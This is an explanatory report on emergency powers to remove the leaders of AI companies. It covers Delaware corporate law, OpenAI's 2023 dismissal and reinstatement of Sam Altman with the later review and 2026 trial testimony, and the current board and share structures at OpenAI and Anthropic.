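# Emergency Powers to Remove the Leaders of AI Companies

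## Who can remove the head of an AI company

An emergency power to remove the leaders of an AI company, or "override power", is a written rule that lets a governing body dismiss or suspend the chief executive, and perhaps other senior people, outside the ordinary process because of a safety emergency. The board, trust or committee that may use this power is called the override body. The rule also needs a trigger, which is the event or finding required before anyone may act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no such rule in November 2023, when its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the best-known attempt to remove the head of an AI company. He returned five days later.

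Anyone drafting an override power has to worry that it might fail in a real emergency, or that it might give some faction a pretext for taking over the company. How serious these risks are depends first on what company law already allows, which is a lot.

### The chain of control

In a US company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the officers, including the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are many large US companies, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Under section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, usually called the charter, is the founding document that the company files with the state. It outranks the bylaws, which are the company's internal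 rules.

Dismissing an officer is easy because Section 142 leaves the choice of officers and the length of their terms to the bylaws or the board, and a typical bylaw lets the board dismiss any officer "either with or without cause, at any time". The quoted words come from the bylaws of TradingScreen, a venture-backed company whose founder tried to oust the chief executive by a written vote of the common shareholders. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Stark and Giovannelli, 2018) explains that the court gave the vote no effect because only the board could hire and fire officers. The same bylaw preserved the officer's contract rights, so a dismissed chief executive may be able to claim severance pay but not reinstatement.

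Directors are harder to remove. By default, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter says otherwise. If the charter lets one class of shares elect particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, a rule that Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces through a 2010 case. So a chief executive who is also a director may stay on the board after it dismisses them as chief executive.

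Something like this happened at Allegro, which sells software for energy trading. Its founder, Eldon Klaassen, held most of the common stock. On 1 November 2012 the other four directors voted him out as chief executive without warning, because they worried about how he would react while he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014) that they did not have to warn him, because directors have no general right to know in advance what will come up at a regular board meeting. A court may set aside a decision that directors obtained by deceit, but Klaassen lost that argument because he had behaved for months as though he accepted the result. He stayed on the board, and seven months after the vote he used his shares to remove one of the four directors. The trial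 court upheld that removal.

Shareholders who want a new chief executive normally have to elect directors who will make the change. In 2015 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers themselves. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* explains that such a bylaw would keep directors from one of their most important functions. A charter can expressly give shareholders that power, but a separate agreement among shareholders is not enough. Stark and Giovannelli advise investors who want a say over the chief executive to put it in the charter. (They also report a hint from the court that a bylaw might validly limit the board's own power to remove officers.) An override power that belongs to anyone other than the board should therefore go in the charter.

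### Benefit corporations, nonprofit parents and trusts

In an ordinary startup, investors are at the top of this chain. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms often hold most of the votes and take board seats, which lets them influence who runs the company. Some AI companies have changed that arrangement, using one or more of the forms below.

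A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty does not change who controls the company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who fears an AI accident cannot. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The directors probably have more freedom than ordinary directors to put safety ahead of returns, but very little in the statute requires them to do so.

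A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business. A charity has no shareholders. Delaware's default rules give the shareholders' role to its members, if it has any, but its charter may change this. As a result, there may be nobody above the charity's board with the right to vote it out.

Most trusts hold property for particular people, but in a purpose trust the trustees look after it for a stated aim. A Delaware charter may give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, so a trust that holds such a class can choose much of a board while owning little of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company, as Caputo (2024) notes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*.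 Electing directors does not let a trust choose the chief executive directly.

### What a written power could add

If a board can already dismiss its chief executive at any time without giving a reason, an emergency power seems redundant.

A recent case about a grocery chain shows how much freedom boards have to remove a chief executive. Arthur Demoulas ran Market Basket, which has ninety stores in New England and almost $8 billion in annual sales, profitably for most of two decades, but he resisted nearly all oversight. In May 2025, three independent directors heard from two sources that his allies were preparing a staff walkout. They suspended him with pay, had a law firm investigate, and dismissed him without cause in September. Demoulas argued that they had relied on rumour and invented grounds so that his sisters could win a family feud. Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*,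 ruled for the directors. Delaware's business judgment rule presumes that directors acted honestly and on an informed basis. Unless the other side disproves this, the court asks only whether the decision was rational. Directors may act on hearsay, and how much to find out before acting is itself a business judgment. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, reads it as confirming that boards may remove even successful chief executives.

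If there is a gap, it is probably more in the evidence that reaches the board than in the board's legal authority to dismiss. Caputo describes how OpenAI worked in October 2024. Its leadership, in effect the chief executive, consulted the board and then appointed the members of the internal group that reviewed dangerous capabilities. The board depended on that group and the testing team beneath it to learn about the dangers. Directors in that position may have every power they need and never learn that they should use it. Market Basket's board had a similar but more mundane problem. The corporate secretary was Demoulas's personal lawyer, who generally wrote the board minutes to protect management, and Demoulas stopped giving the board annual budgets once a lender no longer required them. A written power could give the override body its own access to test results and to the staff who ran the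 tests.

It could also settle who takes over. By default, the bylaws determine how to fill an empty office, and the board fills it if they don't cover the matter, but neither rule ensures that a capable successor is ready. OpenAI's board named two interim chief executives in three days. At Market Basket, a group of executives kept the stores running while the chief executive was suspended, and the finance chief then took over.

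The hardest part of removing the head of an AI company is handling the staff's reaction. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to resign unless Altman returned. A reasonable guess is that staff might take a removal on safety grounds more calmly if they had known for years that it was possible, and roughly how it would go, than if they first read about it in a blog post.

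The gain would be more direct for a trust, because a charter could let it suspend the chief executive itself. A trust that can only elect directors has to replace enough of them, wait for the new ones to meet and hope that they agree. However, a written list of grounds for removal gives a dismissed leader something to contest in court, whereas removal "without cause" leaves almost nothing to contest.

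### Coups, self-coups and emergencies

Political scientists have long studied sudden removals of leaders, and some of their terms are useful here. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt need not be violent, but it must be illegal, which separates a coup from ordinary political pressure. For example, a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008 does not count because it was legal. They consider an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

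Newspapers and law professors sometimes call boardroom fights coups. Under the definition used here, a board that lawfully dismisses its chief executive has not carried out a coup, even if it planned the dismissal in secret.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra powers. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 such events from their data because the executive posed the threat rather than faced it. Self-coups often begin with a state of emergency, a legal condition in which a government may temporarily use powers it ordinarily lacks, such as rule by decree or limits on assembly. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and had to lift it within hours. Political scientists writing in Asia Times class this as a self-coup, and an unusual one because it failed, while about 80% of self-coups succeed.

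Either a leader or the leader's rivals may allege an emergency to get rid of the other. Powell and Thyne point out that governments have a reason to invent coup plots, since a plot gives them an excuse for repression. In a company, the equivalent of a self-coup would be a chief executive citing a crisis to shut out the board, and a badly drafted override power might make that easier.

### Legal, justified, accepted

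People arguing about a removal often confuse three questions that have different answers. The first is whether the removal was legal, which depends on whether those who carried it out had the power to do so and followed the procedure. The second is whether it was justified, meaning that the reasons were true and good enough. The third is whether staff, investors and customers accept it and keep working with whoever is now in charge.

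Delaware courts deal with the first question and part of the second. Laster cites law professor Adolf Berle's 1931 principle that courts test corporate action twice, once for legal power and once for fairness. By the time of the Market Basket trial, nobody disputed the directors' legal power, only their good faith. Acting in good faith is easier than being right, and Laster wrote that only time would tell whether the decisions turned out well. A board could pass both of Berle's tests and still have removed the wrong person for a danger that did not exist.

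A removal can also be illegal and still reasonably be thought justified. The 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, was illegal by definition, but it led to elections in which the coup's leaders barred members of the military from standing.

Acceptance does not reliably follow from either of the other two. An earlier Market Basket board dismissed Demoulas in 2014. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, suppliers stopped filling orders and eventually all the stores closed. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Demoulas returned as chief executive without a judge's order, after he and his sisters bought out the other side of the family for $1.6 billion.

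### Where companies are not like states

Research on coups can help only partly with the design of an override power. A president or prime minister usually has some claim to office that plotters have to overcome, but a board can mostly dismiss a chief executive at will. A removal that would seem outrageous in a government may therefore be routine in a company.

A company also has no army. In many coups, civilians make the first move and the military then decides whether the coup succeeds. Senegal's prime minister failed in 1962 because he could not win over enough soldiers. A company's closest equivalent is its skilled staff, who can block a removal by leaving. A soldier cannot ordinarily resign in the middle of a crisis and join another country's army the next week. OpenAI's employees had roughly that option in 2023, when they wrote to the board that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of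 them. Staff support therefore matters at least as much in an AI company as military support does in a coup.

Courts can also overturn a change in a company's leadership, a check that successful coup plotters seldom face. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets the Court of Chancery decide who validly holds an office, in a fast-track proceeding. Laster recounts how Alex Bäcker, a founder whom the board had removed as chief executive in 2019, got the job back a few months later by misleading another director about what a meeting would decide. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the meeting's decisions could not stand.

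Even a fast-track court can take months to rule. Market Basket's directors dismissed Demoulas in September 2025 and got their judgment in April 2026, whereas the dispute over Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI ended in five days.

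## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Sam Altman was the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so if Altman and Brockman voted together, the board could act against either of them only if the other four all agreed.

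Most of what the public knows about the removal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Nearly everyone involved in the removal testified under oath. The witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had since founded their own AI companies. But lawyers for the other side were able to question them.

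### What the board could do, and what it knew

The board ran OpenAI's nonprofit parent, so it answered to no shareholders. Unlike an ordinary Delaware board, it could remove its own members, and it removed two that November. When it announced the change, OpenAI (2023) described the board's fundamental responsibility as advancing the company's mission and preserving the principles of its Charter, a published statement of aims separate from the certificate of incorporation. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most things at least as well as people) benefits all humanity. The independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, held no shares in OpenAI, so they would not lose money if a decision lowered its value.

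A nonprofit board with that duty may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI never seriously disputed that the board had this power, and its own later review accepted it.

The directors lacked information. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of warning. Zilis has children with Musk and works for one of his companies, which could bias her account, but McCauley also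 cited the lack of warning as a reason for dismissing Altman.

The directors also disagreed over who should sit on the board. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes parts of Toner's and McCauley's depositions (sworn pretrial testimony). OpenAI had considered several AI safety researchers for a board seat. Toner said that Altman stalled, generally proposed people from commercial startups instead, and contributed significantly to a deadlock.

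In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells Poe, a product that uses language models from OpenAI and its competitors, and Altman wrote that this conflict of interest had grown too large. Toner was surprised, because the directors had agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own frontier models would disqualify someone, which Quora was not doing. Brockman instead said that having a customer on the board was causing confusion inside the company. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to supervise them more actively.

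The directors also learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner. Altman had been sitting on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. These accounts come from Toner, and Altman says he never meant to deceive the board. Her accounts explain why some directors distrusted him before anyone wrote a memo.

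### Sutskever's memo

The push to dismiss Altman came from Sutskever. In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyer asked him how long he had been considering the dismissal, and he answered, "At least a year." He would not call this planning, because for most of that time removing Altman was not feasible. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when several directors left in quick succession, including Zilis, who left in 2023, the year Musk launched his own AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever repeated the estimate of about a year at the trial.

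Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and then discussed them with all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He told the lawyers that he thought the right response was to fire Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers complained they had not received.

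Most or all of the screenshots, and much of the rest, came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. One passage alleged that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and told Sutskever, who did not check with Lightcap. Sutskever also did not check a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer. When the lawyer asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

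The passage most relevant to safety also relied on secondhand information. It alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed to go before the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Altman had supposedly cited the opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive, but Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about it. By 2025, Sutskever did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand.

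The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including two senior researchers, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of whether anyone should do so. The accusations could still be true. Sutskever said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, though he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He described secondhand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further, but he and his colleagues seem to have done little investigating.

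Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". This belief was reasonable, since Altman had already tried to move one of the four off the board. Altman had also discussed Toner's departure with Sutskever after she published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever at one point supported asking her to leave. One departure and one friendly appointment would have turned the four-to-two majority against Altman into a tie.

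Judging from the Allegro case, Delaware law probably did not require the board to warn Altman either. But secrecy kept the memo from anyone who might have contradicted it. Sutskever, who had considered removing Altman for a year, later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters.

### Friday 17 November to Tuesday 21 November

On Friday the four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. He had not known about their plan. The directors said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. The statement mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no examples of the lack of candour. A company spokesperson did not immediately respond when the Associated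 Press (2023) asked what it concerned.

The board made Murati interim chief executive and praised her at length. Brockman resigned the same day. So did the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two others, according to reports collected that evening in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." The board had acted within its legal powers, though the accusation was effective rhetoric.

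On Saturday or Sunday (Sutskever was not sure which), the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the idea on a call, though he did not know whether she or Anthropic had contacted the other first. The directors then held a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who sounded excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the proposal, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was probably the most supportive.

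Toner disputed this account on social media soon after the deposition became public, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The question matters because OpenAI's lawyer was building a case that Toner had divided loyalties. The lawyer asked about her links to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link. A brief conversation about a merger after the dismissal is weak evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to bring one about, but it suggests that they had no settled plan for who would run OpenAI without him.

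Executives warned the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. Taken literally, her reply was defensible, because a charity whose purpose is safe AI could conclude that its own company should not survive. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Toner's reply was also alarming for employees to hear from a director who had not told them what Altman had done.

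Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, also turned against the decision to remove him. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and as interim chief executive she moved to rehire him, Fortune (2023) reported. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

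Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, was also discussing whether to hire most of OpenAI's employees. In a text quoted by Heath, Lightcap told Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he put the cost of paying them for their shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Sutskever therefore had about $4 billion at stake while he decided what to do, though he testified that he was not worried about losing it.

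On Monday employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Of roughly 770 employees, 700 signed it (Fortune, 2023). Fan and Nguyen's lower figures are probably from earlier in the day. Sutskever, who had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", also signed. At the trial he said he did so to try to save the company.

After Sutskever withdrew his support for the removal, only three of the four votes against Altman remained. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his board seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Altman rejoined it the following March. Shear, who had been interim chief executive for about two days, called the deal "the pathway that maximized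 safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".

Altman has since described the affair as "its own kind of governance failure", because the board could legally dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work". According to California Insider, he clarified in court that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. The directors therefore kept their legal authority throughout and used it to reverse their own decision.

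### The 2024 law-firm review

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee a review, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not their report.

WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was developing its technology, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

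WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately given their reasons. They had believed that removing Altman would ease management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Taylor added that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But WilmerHale found that they had moved on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", though the board could still have been entitled to remove him.

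The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman had lied to the board, which is what most people wanted to know. Two former directors distrusted the investigation. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever knew of no reason to question the independence of either Taylor or Summers. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what WilmerHale concluded, even though WilmerHale was investigating OpenAI's own chief executive.

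### What the witnesses said in 2026

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The jury saw recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati, and heard Sutskever and Altman in person.

Toner had already publicly accused Altman in 2024 of withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune (2024) reported. In her testimony, she said there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour relating to his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

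McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, and that senior leaders had complained of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. She said directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

Murati's testimony was harder for either side to use. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", that he created chaos and was sometimes deceptive with her, and that these problems continued after he came back. Yet *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She criticized the board's process as neither transparent nor trustworthy. Someone could believe both that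 Altman deceived colleagues and that dismissing him in this way would be worse than keeping him.

Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo and later changed sides. Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." He regretted what he called misunderstandings, and said there had been a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board, who said he had not seen the company put profit above safety. But Kolter joined in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about what Altman told the board in 2023.

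### The verdict

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business, and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the charity. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

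OpenAI won completely, but the ruling was narrow. The jury did not decide Musk's claims that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted badly by trying to hire away its staff.

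The jurors heard about Altman's 2023 dismissal because it bore on his honesty and on OpenAI's commitment to its mission, but they were not asked to decide whether the board was right to dismiss him. The verdict therefore cannot settle whether he lied to the directors, and it vindicates neither him nor Toner and McCauley on that point.

### Safety, dishonesty or both

In its statement, the board attributed Altman's removal to a lack of candour. The law firm WilmerHale agreed, and Toner's summary in court was mostly about honesty and oversight. These accounts alone would suggest that the removal had little to do with safety.

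McCauley's deposition complicates this, because she agreed that each of the six incidents she was asked about had contributed to the decision. The incidents are sorted by subject below, though the sorting is a matter of judgement.

| Incident, as put to McCauley | Candour? | Safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman delayed adding a safety expert to the board | No | Yes |
| He claimed that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | Yes | Yes |
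| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that took place without joint safety board review | Yes | Yes |
| He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Yes | Partly |
| He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board | Yes | No |
| He falsely claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety review | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six are about whether Altman was honest, and at least four involve safety. A board responsible for safe AI depends on its chief executive to learn whether a model has passed a safety review, and it cannot do its job if it does not believe him. Schizer made the same argument at the trial. He said that, assuming Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

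Altman's defenders can reply that the evidence is weakest for the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which matters most for safety. McCauley knew firsthand what she had or hadn't said about Toner, and the directors knew that nobody had told them about ChatGPT. But for GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley cited the screenshots, and the person who compiled them had not checked the story with Kwon. Toner said that the safety board's methods only gradually became "somewhat less slapdash". Such a loose review process makes it easier to believe that there was honest confusion about which products had to go through it.

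The timing also counts against calling the removal a safety emergency. In the published testimony, no director described a model they believed was about to cause harm. Sutskever had waited for enough votes to remove Altman, not for a dangerous test result. The directors' best answer is that they were right to act before the stakes rose, because waiting for a visible danger would have left an untrustworthy person in charge when it arrived. That is a reasonable case for replacing a chief executive, but it does not justify skipping an inquiry.

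The board probably removed Altman for alleged dishonesty, some of it about safety. This fits McCauley's testimony, and it fits WilmerHale's finding if "concerns regarding product safety" means fear of a particular product. It is less certain that the accusations were true. Four people who worked closely with Altman described similar behaviour, which is hard to dismiss, but they had partly relied on one another's accounts, and no court or published investigation has ruled on the accusations.

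### Gaps in the procedure

Several gaps stand out from the testimony and the review:

- OpenAI had no written standard for when safety concerns justified removing its chief executive. The directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" without having agreed in advance how much would be enough.
- Sutskever compiled the evidence, favoured dismissal before he sent it, and then took part in the decision.
- As far as Sutskever knew, nobody interviewed the people whom his memo named as witnesses.
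- Altman had no opportunity to answer the accusations, before the decision or in the days straight after it.
- On at least one question about a safety review, the directors relied on screenshots that an executive had passed along.
- The directors had no fuller explanation ready for employees, for Microsoft or even for their own interim chief executive.
- They appointed Murati without making sure that she supported the decision, and had to replace her within about two days.
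- They discussed a merger with a competitor that same weekend. Nothing in the published testimony suggests that they first settled whether any director had a conflict of interest.
- No outsider examined the decision until Altman was back in charge. The lawyers who then did so reported to two members of the new board, and OpenAI released only a summary.

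## What the rules of AI companies allow today

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules since November 2023. At each company, a body with a public mission now chooses most or all of the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Neither company appears to have a rule for removing its leaders in a safety emergency. Founders have final control at Meta and in Elon Musk's AI business, and a parent company controls Google DeepMind.

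Knowing who can dismiss a chief executive is of little use if someone else can quickly dismiss those people. So for each company it helps to know who holds both powers, on what grounds they can use them, and how many votes they need. It also matters whether any document mentions a safety emergency. If none does, the people using the power have to argue about whether their reasons count while trying to act.

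### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI made commitments to those of California and Delaware so that they would not oppose the change. Although the Foundation owns only 26% of the business, it has the authority to appoint and remove every director. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that confirms this authority.

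In 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman directly, but now there are two boards. The directors of the business can presumably dismiss the chief executive by an ordinary majority without giving a reason, as Delaware boards usually can. If they refuse, the Foundation's board can replace them with people who will. This is slower, but it means that a chief executive cannot keep the job merely by winning over the directors of the business. Nobody seems to have the right to vote out the Foundation's directors, except perhaps their fellow directors, as in 2023.

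Many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this arrangement. If the directors of the business decided to keep Altman, several of them would have to change their minds in their other role before the Foundation could overrule them. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals, which would have left it mainly handing out grants. But she said that for directors with both jobs, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

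At least two of the Foundation's directors are exceptions. Zico Kolter, the AI safety researcher who testified for OpenAI at the trial, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the business's board as a non-voting observer. They can warn of problems from outside the business, but they cannot outvote the Foundation's other directors.

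Kolter also chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California memorandum, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. This is the closest thing to an emergency power in OpenAI's published rules, but it does not let the committee remove the company's leaders.

The power to halt a release is in some ways better than the power to remove a company's leaders. It addresses the danger directly and lets staff and investors keep the leaders they have. Nobody gains control of the company by using it, so it would make a poor pretext for a takeover.

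However, the committee has to hear about a danger before it can stop a release. If it received false reports about safety reviews, like those Altman allegedly gave in 2023, it would not know which release to stop. It is also unclear whether a power over releases would cover a model that OpenAI used only inside the company.

The order of decisions also weakens the board's safety committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but it has to object to a decision that Altman or his delegate has the authority to make. It would be in a stronger position if high-risk models needed its approval before release.

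One of OpenAI's commitments in Delaware bears more directly on dismissing a chief executive. When Kathleen Jennings, the state's attorney general, completed her review in October 2025, she announced that directors of the business must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation normally must. A director who voted to dismiss a chief executive for hiding a dangerous test result could therefore disregard the fall in the company's value. However, the commitment does not define an emergency or describe what the board should do in one.

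Outsiders may never learn how well these rules work. Aprill pointed out that companies have to disclose little about how they govern themselves. Even over several years, the public record might look the same whether or not OpenAI's directors used their powers.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's rules are newer. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its plan for governing the listed company is in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. In that filing, Anthropic told investors that it had a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", which includes five kinds of shares.

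| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
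| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, since February 2026 the trust has had the right to fill four of them with its Class T share. The general vote fills the other three. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill those three seats whatever the public shareholders want. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

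The seven founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. While all seven remain, the Amodeis therefore need two more founders to decide how the share votes. A chief executive who had lost his co-founders' confidence could not rely on the share to protect him.

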